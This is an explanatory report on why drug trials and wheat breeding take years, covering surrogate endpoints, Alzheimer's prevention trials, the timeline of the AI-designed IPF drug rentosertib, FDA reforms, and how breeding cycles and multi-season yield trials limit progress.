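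Supporters of surrogates reply that CAST is a reason to choose them carefully, and that waiting to count deaths delays drugs that could save lives. Budish and colleagues cite the Framingham Heart Study, a publicly funded project that has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. It found that high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol were major risk factors for heart disease. Later trials confirmed that lowering them helped, and regulators began to accept both as surrogates. Almost all of the drugs behind the later fall in heart disease deaths were approved based on one or the other. Without these surrogates, some of the drugs might never have been worth developing. In cancer, the leukaemia drug imatinib won accelerated approval in 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it, because it cleared leukaemia cells from the blood. In the main follow-up trial, about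 83% of the patients who started on it were alive after ten years.

Framingham researchers spent decades establishing the link between cholesterol and heart disease, and every later drug trial could use the result. A good surrogate therefore moves most of the waiting to an earlier project that serves many drugs. Companies have little reason to pay for that project, since their competitors would benefit just as much. Even a good surrogate can fail for a drug that works by a new mechanism. Torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol by about 25% and raised the "good" HDL cholesterol by 72%, but Pfizer stopped a trial of it in 2006 because 93 people had died on the drug, compared with 59 in the comparison group.

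### Preventing Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's prevention is difficult because the disease is very slow and researchers still dispute its best-known surrogate, amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain long before memory fails. The delay between the first abnormal amyloid levels and dementia may be as long as 30 years, according to *Change in Digital Cognitive Test Performance between Solanezumab and Placebo Groups*. In people who already have symptoms, antibodies that clear amyloid slow decline modestly. It took a 76-week trial to show this for one of them, donanemab, and people with less advanced disease benefited more. Many researchers therefore want to treat people before symptoms appear, but such people decline so slowly that a trial has to follow them for years.

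Three large trials have taken this approach in people who have raised amyloid but no known inherited cause.

| Trial | Antibody | First year | Planned follow-up per person | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A4 | Solanezumab | 2014 | 240 weeks | No benefit (2023) |
| AHEAD 3-45 | Lecanemab | 2020 | 216 weeks | Expected in 2028 |
| TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 | Donanemab | 2021 | Until enough people have declined | Expected in 2027 |

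The expected dates come from *Can we detect and treat Alzheimer's disease a decade before dementia?* (Sperling, 2026), a talk by a Harvard neurologist who works on these trials. In August 2026 she expected the donanemab result within a year, but the main data collection is due to end in November 2027, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry in AI Analytics' *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*.

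A4 enrolled more than 1,100 people aged 65 to 85 and gave half of them solanezumab every four weeks for about four and a half years. The treated group's scores on memory and thinking tests fell as much as the placebo group's. *Amyloid antibody therapy for early-stage Alzheimer's disease* reports that amyloid rose by 11.6 units on the standard scale in the treated group and by 19.3 in the placebo group, so the drug slowed the build-up without reversing it. Amyloid may be the wrong target at this stage, or the drug may have been too weak. Donanemab and lecanemab remove much of the existing amyloid, so their trials are a better test of whether amyloid is the right target. By the time A4's results arrived, nine years after the trial began, both of these antibodies had succeeded in people with symptoms.

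Participants in the donanemab trial receive only nine monthly infusions, and clinicians spend nearly all the remaining time watching for decline. The trial is event-driven, like the COVID-19 vaccine trials, but an event takes longer to establish. Clinicians test each participant every six months, and a decline counts only if it appears at two tests in a row. To make events more frequent, the organisers looked for people at high risk, using a blood test for p-tau217, a protein fragment that rises with Alzheimer's changes in the brain. *Donanemab in preclinical Alzheimer's disease* (Yaari, Holdridge and colleagues, 2025) reports that they screened 63,124 people over two and a half years and enrolled 2,196. This selection probably affects the trial's length more than any other part of its design. In data that Sperling presents, more than half of the people with the highest levels of Alzheimer's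 markers went on to mild impairment or dementia within five years.

The drawback is that the trial tests treatment fairly late. At the start, 664 participants already had a rating of questionable or mild impairment on the main clinical scale, although all had passed a telephone test of memory and thinking. Success would show that donanemab delays decline in people who are perhaps a few years from symptoms. Testing whether treatment works better 15 years earlier would require a separate, much longer trial.

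Each participant in lecanemab's trial takes part for a fixed 216 weeks. The first joined in July 2020, and the last visit for the main result is due in December 2028, according to registry details reproduced in Syfrah (2020). The 216 weeks account for about half of those eight and a half years, and most of the rest is the time between the first participant joining and the last. Brain scans during the trial might support an earlier, accelerated approval, according to Sperling's slides. That would depend on amyloid being a good enough surrogate in people without symptoms.

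The FDA has relied on amyloid before, with mixed results. In 2021 it gave accelerated approval to aducanumab because the drug cleared amyloid, although one of its two large trials had found no benefit to patients and the agency's outside advisers had opposed approval. The manufacturer dropped the drug in 2024, before finishing the follow-up trial. The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval on the same surrogate in January 2023. A large trial had already found that it slowed decline, so full approval followed in July.

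The evidence for the surrogate has improved somewhat. epocrates' *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer's progression* (2025) summarises an analysis of 1,582 people with early symptoms. The researchers sorted them into ten groups by the lowest amyloid level each person had reached after treatment began, and found slower decline in the groups with less amyloid. The amyloid level accounted for 73% of the variation between groups on one clinical scale and 87% on another. But the levels were not randomly assigned, so people who reached a low level may have had milder disease to begin with. The analysis also covered only people with symptoms. The prevention trials have to run their full length partly because they are the first real chance to check whether removing amyloid predicts a clinical benefit in people without symptoms. If it does, later drugs might not need such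 long trials.

The longest wait is in a trial for families with rare mutations that cause Alzheimer's at a fairly predictable age. It aims to treat people with an antibody called remternetug before much amyloid has built up. Sperling expects its result in 2034.

### Fixed periods for safety

In January 2023 the FDA refused donanemab accelerated approval because it wanted data from at least 100 people treated for 12 months, and the early trial had too few. The drug cleared amyloid so quickly that many patients in that trial had stopped treatment after six months. The FDA gave full approval in July 2024, after the 76-week trial.

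That figure matches ICH E1, a 1994 international guideline for drugs used long-term in conditions that are not life-threatening. It recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug in total, with 300 to 600 of them treated for six months and at least 100 for a year. One reason is that most side effects of long-term drugs first appear within a few months. The other is statistical. As in the vaccine trials, if none of 100 people has a particular reaction in a year, it probably affects fewer than 3%. Only a longer period can reveal harm that begins later, so the guideline is a compromise, and it recommends more time when there is a specific reason to expect late harm. It seldom delays a drug whose main trial lasts longer than a year.

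Cancer tests in animals take longer. For drugs that people will take for six months or more, regulators have traditionally expected companies to dose rats for two years, which is most of a rat's life, and then examine them for tumours. They have also asked for a mouse study, which can use genetically modified animals that develop tumours within six months. With preparation and tissue examination, the rat study can take about three years. Companies usually run it alongside the human trials, so it often doesn't delay the drug, but it could if the human trials became much faster.

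Regulators waive some of these studies. Drugs for advanced cancer generally don't need them, since the patients cannot wait and face a much greater danger from the disease. Since 2022 companies have also been able to argue that a two-year rat study would add nothing useful, based on what is known about the drug's target, whether the drug damages DNA or disturbs hormones, and how rats' tissues looked after six months of treatment. When regulators and companies tried this approach on real drugs beforehand, they judged that they could have skipped roughly a quarter of the rat studies. For those drugs, the two-year wait was needed only to satisfy the rule. For the others, researchers still had a question they could answer only by letting the animals age, although it is disputed how well tumours in rats predict cancer in people.

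Gene therapies have the longest follow-up. Some permanently insert new DNA into a patient's cells, which can cause cancer if the DNA lands next to the wrong gene. The FDA recommends following these patients for 15 years. Nearly all of the follow-up happens after approval, so it doesn't delay approval, but patients who receive the treatment in the meantime accept a risk that nobody can yet measure. In 2022, the FDA approved Skysona, a gene therapy for boys with a fatal brain disease. Two years later, doctors reported that 7 of the 67 boys treated in its trials had developed blood cancers, diagnosed 14 to 92 months after treatment. A larger trial might have caught the early cases before approval, but it would still have missed a cancer that takes more than seven years to appear.

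## An AI-designed drug in human trials: where the time goes

Trials in early prostate cancer and Alzheimer's disease are long mainly because the diseases progress slowly. Rentosertib, a pill for a fatal lung disease, needs much less of this waiting, since patients take it for 12 weeks in one trial and 52 weeks in the next. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, still expects the drug to take about eleven years from choice of target to approval. Insilico used AI to pick the target and design the molecule, which took 18 months. The remaining nine and a half years are spent testing the drug and waiting between tests.

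The disease is idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The existing drugs nintedanib and pirfenidone slow the loss of lung function but do not reverse it.

### From target to phase 3

In 2019 Insilico's software ranked possible targets using gene activity in patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and published papers, trials and grant applications. It put a protein called TNIK at the top of one list, although nobody had studied TNIK as a target for IPF. A second program then proposed molecules that would fit into a pocket of the protein and block it, and chemists made some of them. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the early molecules bound tightly to TNIK, but liver enzymes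 broke them down too quickly and they dissolved poorly. The team had to improve the design and test again.

Insilico chose its final candidate in February 2021, according to its account on Springer Nature Communities, *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug Discovered and Designed*. After more animal studies, it ran a trial with very small doses and then phase 1 trials in New Zealand, with 78 healthy participants, and China. The medical news outlet AJMC reports that the company counts 30 months from the start of the search to the end of the first human tests.

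The phase 2a trial, a small first test in patients, ran in China from April 2023 to August 2024. It enrolled 71 people with IPF at 22 hospitals and assigned 17 of them to a placebo and 18 to each of three doses. Participants took the pills for 12 weeks and could continue their usual medicines.

The trial's main aim was to check safety. Most patients had at least one medical complaint during the trial, and rates were similar in all groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium as rare side effects. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which is roughly three to five litres in a healthy adult. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo.

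The result is encouraging because a rise is unusual in this disease. But each average comes from fewer than 20 people, so a few atypical patients could change it a lot. Twelve weeks is also too short to tell whether the improvement lasts.

The phase 3 trial should answer both questions. It will enroll 320 patients and measure how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks, according to Respiratory Therapy. This trial also relies on a surrogate endpoint, because waiting for deaths would take longer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose. The company expects to enroll the last patient in November 2028, have results in December 2029 and receive approval in September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*), by which time many people diagnosed with IPF today will have died.

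### Where the eleven years go

Each phase of a trial programme has much the same steps. The company writes a plan, makes the drug, signs contracts with hospitals and gets ethics approval. The hospitals recruit patients, treat and follow them, and then statisticians analyse the data. If the result is good, the company prepares the next phase or applies for approval for the drug.

The table divides rentosertib's schedule into these steps as closely as the published dates allow. Some dates are approximate, and everything after September 2026 is planned.

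| Step | Dates | Months | What mainly sets the duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target to candidate | Aug 2019 to Feb 2021 | 18 | Design and laboratory work |
| Animal studies, first human tests, preparing phase 2a | Feb 2021 to Apr 2023 | 26 | Biology and administration |
| Phase 2a recruitment | Apr 2023 to May 2024 | 13 | Number of hospitals and patients |
| Last patient's treatment | May to Aug 2024 | 3 | Biology |
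| Gap before phase 3 | Aug 2024 to Sep 2026 | 25 | Mostly administration |
| Phase 3 recruitment | Sep 2026 to Nov 2028 | 26 | Number of hospitals and patients |
| Last patient's treatment | Nov 2028 to Nov 2029 | 12 | Biology |
| Analysis | Nov to Dec 2029 | 1 | Administration |
| Preparing the application | Dec 2029 to Mar 2030 | 3 | Administration |
| Regulatory review | Mar to Sep 2030 | 6 | Administration |

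The total is 133 months. Insilico says early drug discovery usually takes two and a half to four years, so by finishing in 18 months it saved 12 to 30 months. Without that saving, the programme would have taken 145 to 163 months, so AI shortened it by about 8% to 18%. Finding the candidate instantly would have saved only another 18 months. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, told reporters that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

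Biological processes account for little of this time. The two treatment periods take up 15 of the 115 months after Insilico chose its candidate. Some of the animal studies and phase 1 tests also needed a fixed amount of time, but most of the schedule from April 2023 onwards consists of recruiting patients and waiting between trials.

Recruitment is slow because each hospital finds few suitable patients. In phase 2a, the average hospital enrolled about one patient every four months. The phase 3 plan, with 320 patients at about 50 hospitals over 26 months, would require almost the same rate. IPF is rare. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.8 new cases a year per 100,000 people in the United States. Doubling the number of hospitals would save about 13 months in phase 3 if the new ones recruited as well as the others and all opened on time. The company would have to sign a contract and obtain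 ethics approval for each new hospital.

The 25-month gap, which was longer than the whole phase 2a trial, is harder to explain. Insilico had to analyse the phase 2a results and plan the next trial, and it published the full results in 2025. Regulators also normally expect animal studies of six to nine months before people take a new drug for a year, and these may account for part of the gap. The company at first intended to discuss an intermediate phase 2b trial with regulators. It later decided to skip that trial in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. It was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at the time, so raising money may have contributed to the delay.

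If Insilico had cut the gap to six months and used twice as many hospitals in both trials, it could have saved a little over three years. That is more than AI saved in discovery, and patients would have taken the drug for just as long.

Analysis, application and review could also go much faster. These steps will take ten months for rentosertib, but they took less than four weeks for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. An ordinary drug would not get the staff and attention that governments gave to a pandemic vaccine.

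### What drug companies reported in 2026

Other companies described similar gains in discovery. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reprints a Reuters report based on interviews with scientists at several of the largest. Novartis said that going from project start to drug candidate now takes 18 months to two years, down from three years. Sanofi expects AI to shorten early discovery by 20% to 25% within two years and perhaps by half within five. In an investment bank TD Cowen survey of 80 industry leaders and insiders, reported savings in time and cost before human testing were as high as 70%, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026).

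Novo Nordisk reported that it used to need around eight rounds of designing, making and testing molecules, at eight weeks per round. It now needs three rounds of four weeks. If the rounds run one after another, the total has fallen from about 64 weeks to 12. Cutting the number of rounds contributed slightly more to this gain than shortening each round, so better predictions helped at least as much as faster laboratory work.

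These figures come from the companies themselves, which have reasons to sound optimistic. But the figures are plausible, and they agree fairly well with one another and with Insilico's dates.

A few of the claimed savings are in the trials themselves. Sanofi said it saved at least a year on its asthma drug lunsekimig because an AI-assisted analysis let it skip a dose-selection study. Bristol Myers Squibb expects AI in its clinical operations to help cut cycle times by 30% compared with a few years ago, according to Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI’s ‘measurable impact’*. Recruitment, the gap and the final paperwork add up to 74 months in rentosertib's schedule, so a 30% cut would save 22 months, about as much as faster discovery did. But the 30% is a forecast, and hospitals and regulators control part of those 74 months.

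Faster discovery has not yet brought large numbers of drugs into human trials. Researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates at 69 companies in March 2026, up from around 117 eight months earlier, and most were still in early stages. Insilico had named 31 candidates by July, of which 13 had permission to enter human trials and only rentosertib had reached phase 3. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped compile the count, expects a sharp rise over the next three years, but he doubts that AI drugs will win approval any sooner, because human trials and regulators will still delay them.

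AI-discovered drugs have a mixed record so far. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that they tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1. That advantage may not last into later trials. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate a drug, so success there is weak evidence that the drug treats the disease. A Verge Genomics candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, failed to get beyond an early trial.

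Insilico's team wrote in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, when the phase 2a results came out, that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing. The company describes rentosertib's phase 3 trial as the world's first for a drug designed with generative AI. If that is right, no such drug can have won approval through the usual route by late 2026. (The answer may be different for drugs that chemists found with older kinds of software, because the industry has used computers in drug design for decades.)

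### Would better molecules shorten trials?

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trial programmes would produce twice as many approved drugs, but each one might take just as long to reach patients.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that trials would also get faster, perhaps taking one year, as AI becomes better at designing drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Asimov Press, 2026), Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Being confident that a drug works doesn't shorten the time hospitals need to recruit patients, or the time patients' bodies need to respond to the drug and develop side effects.

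Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can imitate it unusually well in rats by removing their ovaries, and 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of about 57.8% across diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage trials. Fractures are infrequent, so a phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. The cost of trials may not be the whole explanation, because cheap generic drugs probably discourage companies too. Still, the example shows that a human trial can take years even when animal tests predict results well.

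Teslo goes a little too far in separating the quality of a drug from the speed of its trial. As in cancer trials, a stronger drug needs a smaller trial. A drug with twice the effect that the rentosertib trial was designed to detect could in principle be tested on 80 patients instead of 320. At the planned rate, recruiting them would take six and a half months instead of 26. They would still take the drug for a year, and regulators might want more patients to assess safety. The company would also need good evidence of the larger effect beforehand, which a group of 18 patients cannot provide. Teslo mentions that organisers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but does not consider that a general solution.

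She also questions whether AI can become reliable enough at predicting success without many more human trials. Most of today's systems learn mainly from cell and animal data, and results in animals often do not carry over to people. Better models need data from human trials, so they cannot improve much faster than those trials produce results. Small early trials matter most for this purpose because they are relatively quick and researchers can measure much more than whether the drug worked.

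Suppose a company uses the human results from each drug to design the next one. At rentosertib's pace of 30 months from target to the end of first human tests, the company could complete four rounds in ten years. If it saved a year per round, it could complete six or seven. Using a model that learns from many drugs at once would make the company less dependent on this sequence, but it would still have to wait for the first results.

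### Operation TrialBlazer

Teslo proposes removing administrative delays, and the US government began a programme with a similar aim in June 2026. Operation TrialBlazer, run by the Department of Health and Human Services, covers both early and late trials. Many of its first measures concern the application that a company must file with the FDA before giving a new drug to people in the United States. The FDA then has 30 days to object, but preparing the application can take much longer.

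According to the FDA (2026), some companies have submitted more manufacturing data than a first human trial requires. The agency rewrote its guidance to clarify what it needs at this stage and set up a contact centre to answer companies' questions. It estimates that companies can save 6 to 12 months by preparing only the required data, though a company that already did this would save nothing. A saving of that size would shorten a schedule like rentosertib's by roughly 5% to 9%.

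In September the FDA launched a pilot programme for first human studies (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Under its June proposal, drug companies would prepare their applications with university hospitals or other qualified research organisations and submit them in parts. The FDA hopes that better applications will give it fewer reasons to put trials on hold. Its acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, has reported strong public interest (RAPS, *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*). It is too early to tell whether the pilot saves time.

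Most early trials in Australia can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review the plan. Teslo reports that Australian sites can begin giving patients a drug about twice as fast, but her figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. She would keep the FDA's closer involvement for riskier treatments, such as new kinds of gene therapy.

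Zhavoronkov told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that Insilico chose China for phase 2a because the country has many IPF patients and enrolls them very efficiently. A similar US trial, planned for 60 people, was still recruiting when the Chinese trial of 71 had finished. The comparison is rough because the two trials may not have started together. Faster FDA permission would not by itself help US hospitals find patients.

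Some of the delay also comes from the companies. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, quotes Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of QuantHealth, who says that sponsors often design trials poorly and that quicker regulation does not guarantee scientific success. QuantHealth applies AI to clinical trials, so it has an interest in this argument. But the FDA's estimate partly supports him, since it concerns data that companies prepared unnecessarily. The largest gap in rentosertib's schedule, the 25 months between its Chinese trials, came after the first human studies, so a quicker start to those studies would not have shortened it.

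## Wheat breeding: generations and growing seasons

A new wheat variety usually takes 12 to 16 years to get from the first cross to farmers' fields, which is longer than the 11 years Insilico expects for rentosertib. Wheat breeders wait mainly for plants to reproduce and for the weather to vary, because they can usually grow only one generation and run one yield trial a year in a field.

### From first cross to farmers' fields

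A breeder crosses two parents with different strengths, such as high yield and resistance to rust (a fungal disease), by moving pollen from one to the other. If both parents are pure lines, the first generation of offspring, called F1, is uniform. The next generation, F2, varies because each plant inherits a different combination of the original parents' genes.

Farmers need a variety that breeds true, so that its seed grows into the same kind of plant every year. Wheat normally pollinates itself, and each generation of this "selfing" halves the number of genes that a plant carries in two different versions. An F2 plant still has two versions of half the genes that differed between the parents, while an F6 plant has two versions of about 3% of them.

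The schedule below comes from the University of Idaho's *Breeding Self-Pollinated Crops*.

| Years | Stage | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Crossing | 400 to 800 first crosses, then further crosses |
| 3–7 | Selfing and early selection | Growing F1 to F5 and keeping 5–15% of the F5 rows |
| 8–10 | Breeders' own yield trials | Two environments at first, then more |
| 11–13 | Regional and state trials | Comparing the last few lines across several states |
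| 13–16 | Seed multiplication | Four classes of seed, one per year, while trials continue |

Breeders discard nearly all their candidate lines. In Nebraska, they plant 45,000 rows in the fifth year, each from a single head of wheat, and harvest 1,800 of them. By the eighth year 56 lines remain, and in the twelfth the breeders may release one, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *How a New Wheat Cultivar is Developed*. By then they have tested it in more than 100 location-years (one location-year is one site in one season).

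Many countries also require official trials. Germany's last three years and use up to 30 sites. More than 100 winter wheats enter each year and 15–20% pass (Laidig, Piepho and colleagues, 2016, *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield*). The German states then usually test the successful varieties for two more years before recommending them to farmers. The United States has no such requirement for wheat, yet breeders in Nebraska and Idaho test for at least as long. This suggests that breeders would keep most of the trial period even if it were not required.

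Seed multiplication is slow because breeders start with so little seed. According to the Canadian farm magazine GrainsWest (2015), the first stage takes three years, runs alongside the registration trials and produces about half a tonne. At 120 kg per hectare, that is enough to sow about four hectares. If each hectare yields four tonnes, each harvest can sow 33 times the area it came from, so two more harvests give enough seed for about 4,600 hectares. Nebraska's breeders start multiplying their best lines a year before they decide which to release. Like the vaccine companies that made doses before they had trial results, they accept that some of this work will be wasted.

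### The breeder's equation

The best lines also become parents of the next crosses, so breeding is a repeating cycle. Breeders calculate its rate of progress with a formula that *In pursuit of a better world* calls the breeder's equation:

gain per year = i × r × s / L

Selection intensity, i, measures how far the chosen parents are above the average. Accuracy, r, is the correlation between the breeder's estimate of a plant's genetic value and its true value. The genetic spread, s, is the standard deviation of those true values, and L is the number of years from one set of parents to the next.

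Suppose one breeder tests lines thoroughly in the field, with an accuracy of 0.8 and a six-year cycle. Another uses a rougher method with an accuracy of 0.5 and a two-year cycle. If both select the best 10% (i = 1.75) from lines with a genetic spread of 0.4 tonnes per hectare, the first gains 0.09 tonnes per hectare a year and the second 0.18. The rougher method produces about 1.9 times the annual gain, and it would stay ahead unless its accuracy fell below 0.27.

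Extra accuracy is also expensive. *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs* gives the example of raising heritability, the share of the measured variation that is genetic, from 0.6 to 0.8, which may require many more trial sites. Because accuracy is the square root of heritability, this increases the gain per year by only 15%, whereas halving the breeding cycle doubles it.

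But L is not the time a variety takes to reach farmers. A breeder who crosses new parents every two years still has to turn the offspring into pure lines, test them and multiply their seed. Shorter cycles make each year's new varieties better than they would otherwise have been, even if each takes as long as before to develop.

### Faster generations

Wheat flowers sooner when days are long. In speed breeding, growers keep plants under lights for about 22 hours a day at a controlled temperature and often harvest the seed before it is fully ripe. *Speed breeding is a powerful tool to accelerate crop research and breeding* (Watson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) reports up to six generations of spring wheat a year, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse. Newer lighting methods could give more than seven, according to the review *Rapid generation advancement in soybean*.

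Winter wheat is slower because it must go through a cold period before it flowers. Dhakal, Sandro and Gutiérrez (2025), in *Optimized protocol for high-throughput vernalization with speed breeding in winter wheat*, tested 12 winter wheats, including types from the American Midwest. Longer days brought maturity forward by 17 days, and sowing the seed 1 cm deep instead of 2.5 cm saved another five. A generation still took about 150 days, so a breeder could fit in only two a year.

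A Korean team (Cha, Park and colleagues, *Acceleration of wheat breeding*, 2023) achieved four generations a year with both spring and winter wheat. Reaching F6 in their fields takes 68 to 71 months. Their method cut the time from crossing to the first field test by more than half. Height and flowering date in the glasshouse matched field results fairly well, so breeders could select for them there. Selection for the main components of yield, such as the number of grains per head, still had to wait for a field test.

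Doubled haploids avoid repeated selfing. Technicians grow plants from cells that carry only one set of chromosomes, then use a chemical to double that set. Both copies of every gene are then identical, so the plant breeds true at once. *Speed breeding* (Blinkov, Kroupin and colleagues, 2025) reports that producing the seed takes 1 to 1.5 years, though some plants respond poorly and others grow without chlorophyll. In the University of Idaho schedules, doubled-haploid lines reach the field as rows in the fourth year, and ordinary lines in the seventh. The Canadian wheat breeder Curtis Pozniak says in GrainsWest (2024) that such methods can take a couple of years off a process of about ten.

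Neither method shortens the trials. If Idaho's breeders could produce pure lines instantly, they would save the first seven of their 16 years but still need the other nine. They could save perhaps two or three more years by multiplying seed earlier, at the risk of wasting it.

### Choosing parents by their DNA

Genomic selection shortens L by removing the field trial from the breeding cycle. Breeders first measure the yield of a large group of plants and read thousands of markers in each plant's DNA. A statistical model estimates how the markers relate to yield. Breeders can then predict seedlings' yields from their DNA and cross the most promising ones within months, without growing them in a field.

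*Results from rapid-cycle recurrent genomic selection in spring bread wheat* (Dreisigacker, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this at CIMMYT, an international wheat and maize research centre in Mexico. The team trained a model on 1,609 lines, ran three cycles of crossing in a greenhouse, and compared lines from each cycle in field trials over two seasons. Average yield rose from 6.88 tonnes per hectare in the original parents to 7.73 in the third cycle, or 0.28 tonnes per cycle. The programme should have taken three and a half years but took five because the team had to repeat two cycles. The gain was therefore 0.187 tonnes per hectare a year, compared with roughly 0.03 to 0.10 in earlier CIMMYT studies of conventional selection. *Rapid Cycling Genomic Selection in a Multiparental Tropical Maize Population* reports a gain of 0.100 tonnes per hectare a year in maize.

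The wheat figure is probably too optimistic. Almost two-thirds of the improvement came between the parents and the first cycle, and that gain depended on one season in which the parents did very badly. From the first cycle to the third, yield rose by only 0.31 tonnes, or about 0.16 tonnes per cycle. The earlier studies also covered 8 to 50 years, and a programme can rarely keep up its initial rate of gain for that long.

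The model's limited accuracy is also a problem. Its predictions correlated with measured yield at most at 0.50 within a family of related plants and 0.31 between families. The correlation with true genetic value is somewhat higher, because measured yield contains errors. With an accuracy of 0.31, the hasty breeder in the earlier example would be only 16% faster than the careful one. Predictions also tend to get worse as each cycle moves further from the plants the model was trained on, so breeders have to return to the field for new data.

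Newer AI models learn from DNA without yield data. PlantCaduceus, which a Cornell-led team published in 2025, is a language model trained on the genomes of 16 flowering plants. It can identify mutations that are likely to be harmful because they break patterns evolution has preserved. That should help breeders choose parents and find places to edit. But evolution did not select wheat for yield in a fertilised field, so a model still needs field results to predict yield, and these arrive once a year.

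Gene editing can also save generations, because breeders can change a gene directly in a good variety. To move a useful gene into that variety by crossing, they have to cross the offspring back to it for several generations to remove the rest of the other parent's genes. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that they had edited wheat to produce more of the compound apigenin. The plants encouraged soil bacteria to capture nitrogen from the air, and yielded more than unedited wheat when fertiliser was scarce. Editing works best for traits like this one, where changing a few genes has a large effect. Yield in general depends on many genes with small effects. Edited plants also need field trials like any others.

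### Why one season is not enough

The CIMMYT trial shows how misleading a single season can be. The third-cycle lines yielded 27% more than the original parents in 2020–21, but only 1% more at the same site in 2021–22. A breeder who saw only one harvest might have judged the method highly effective or abandoned it, depending on the year.

Varieties respond differently to drought, heat and frost, so their ranking changes from year to year. Some traits can't be observed every year. For example, breeders can select for stripe rust resistance only when there is enough of the disease to infect susceptible plants, as Guy, Zemetra and colleagues (1993) explain in *Small grain variety development and adaptation in Idaho*.

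The statistics show why more sites do not solve this problem. If breeders test a variety at l locations in each of y years, the variance of its average yield around its true value is:

variance = GL / l + GY / y + E / (l × y)

GL is the variance caused by varieties responding differently to different locations, and GY is the equivalent for years. E is the remaining variance, including measurement error and the effect of a particular site in a particular year. Adding locations shrinks the GL and E terms. The GY term shrinks only with more years, because a dry spring across the whole region affects all the sites together.

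In *A data-driven simulation platform to predict cultivars’ performances under uncertain weather conditions* (2020), de los Campos, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues estimated GL at 0.032 and GY at 0.042 squared tonnes per hectare in French wheat trials. That leaves roughly 0.14 for E. These values give the following typical errors.

| Trials | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 locations, 1 year | 0.24 |
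| 30 locations, 1 year | 0.22 |
| Unlimited locations, 1 year | 0.20 |
| 10 locations, 3 years | 0.15 |

Thirty trials spread over three years are therefore more informative than any number of trials in one year. Laidig and colleagues found that German breeders had improved winter wheat yields by about 0.056 tonnes per hectare a year. An error of 0.20 tonnes is only about 2% of the average yield of 9.5 tonnes, but it equals more than three years of that progress.

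The case for two more years of trials is stronger when the varieties are similar. The French varieties differed a lot, so one year at 30 sites would already give an accuracy of about 0.9 across all of them. The finalists in a breeding programme are much more alike. If their genetic spread is only 0.2 tonnes, the accuracy is 0.68 after one year at 30 sites and 0.80 after three years at ten sites. The French trials treated every plot with fungicide, so they probably understate how much varieties differ between years when farmers spray less.

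### Replacing seasons with sites or simulations

Breeders could try to sample several kinds of weather in one year by choosing contrasting sites, which should help if the sites are far enough apart to have separate droughts and frosts. They can also grow a second crop in the other hemisphere, as many already do to gain a generation. But sites also differ in soil, day length and diseases, so a variety that does well in Chile may not suit Nebraska.

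Jiao, Yu and colleagues tested whether two Chinese sites in one year could replace two years at one site (*Spatiotemporal stability of DUS characteristics in maize*, 2026). They grew 116 kinds of maize and reported 94% accuracy in telling varieties apart, higher than with the two-year method. France already uses a similar one-year test for some maize. These tests establish only that a new variety is distinct and uniform, using traits such as leaf colour and ear shape, many of which hardly change with the weather. For such traits, the second year seems to be largely a habit that regulators could drop, but the result does not apply to yield.

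Breeders could also simulate years in which a line was not tested. De los Campos and colleagues trained a model on 25,841 yield records from 481 French varieties, the varieties' DNA markers, and 106 measures of growing conditions. They used it to predict the yields of 28 varieties at 16 sites in the weather of each year from 2000 to 2015. A breeder could use such predictions to estimate how a line might yield in a drought that did not occur during its trials.

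When the researchers withheld some trials from the model, its predictions correlated with the actual yields within those trials at 0.58. For varieties with no trials in its training data, the correlation was only 0.25. They concluded that a variety needs at least one year of real testing before simulation becomes useful. Even 0.58 may overstate how well the model would predict an entirely new season, because its training data usually included other trials from the same season. A simulation based on old weather also can't anticipate a new disease. In 2011 a new strain of yellow rust spread through Europe and overcame the resistance of several wheat varieties.

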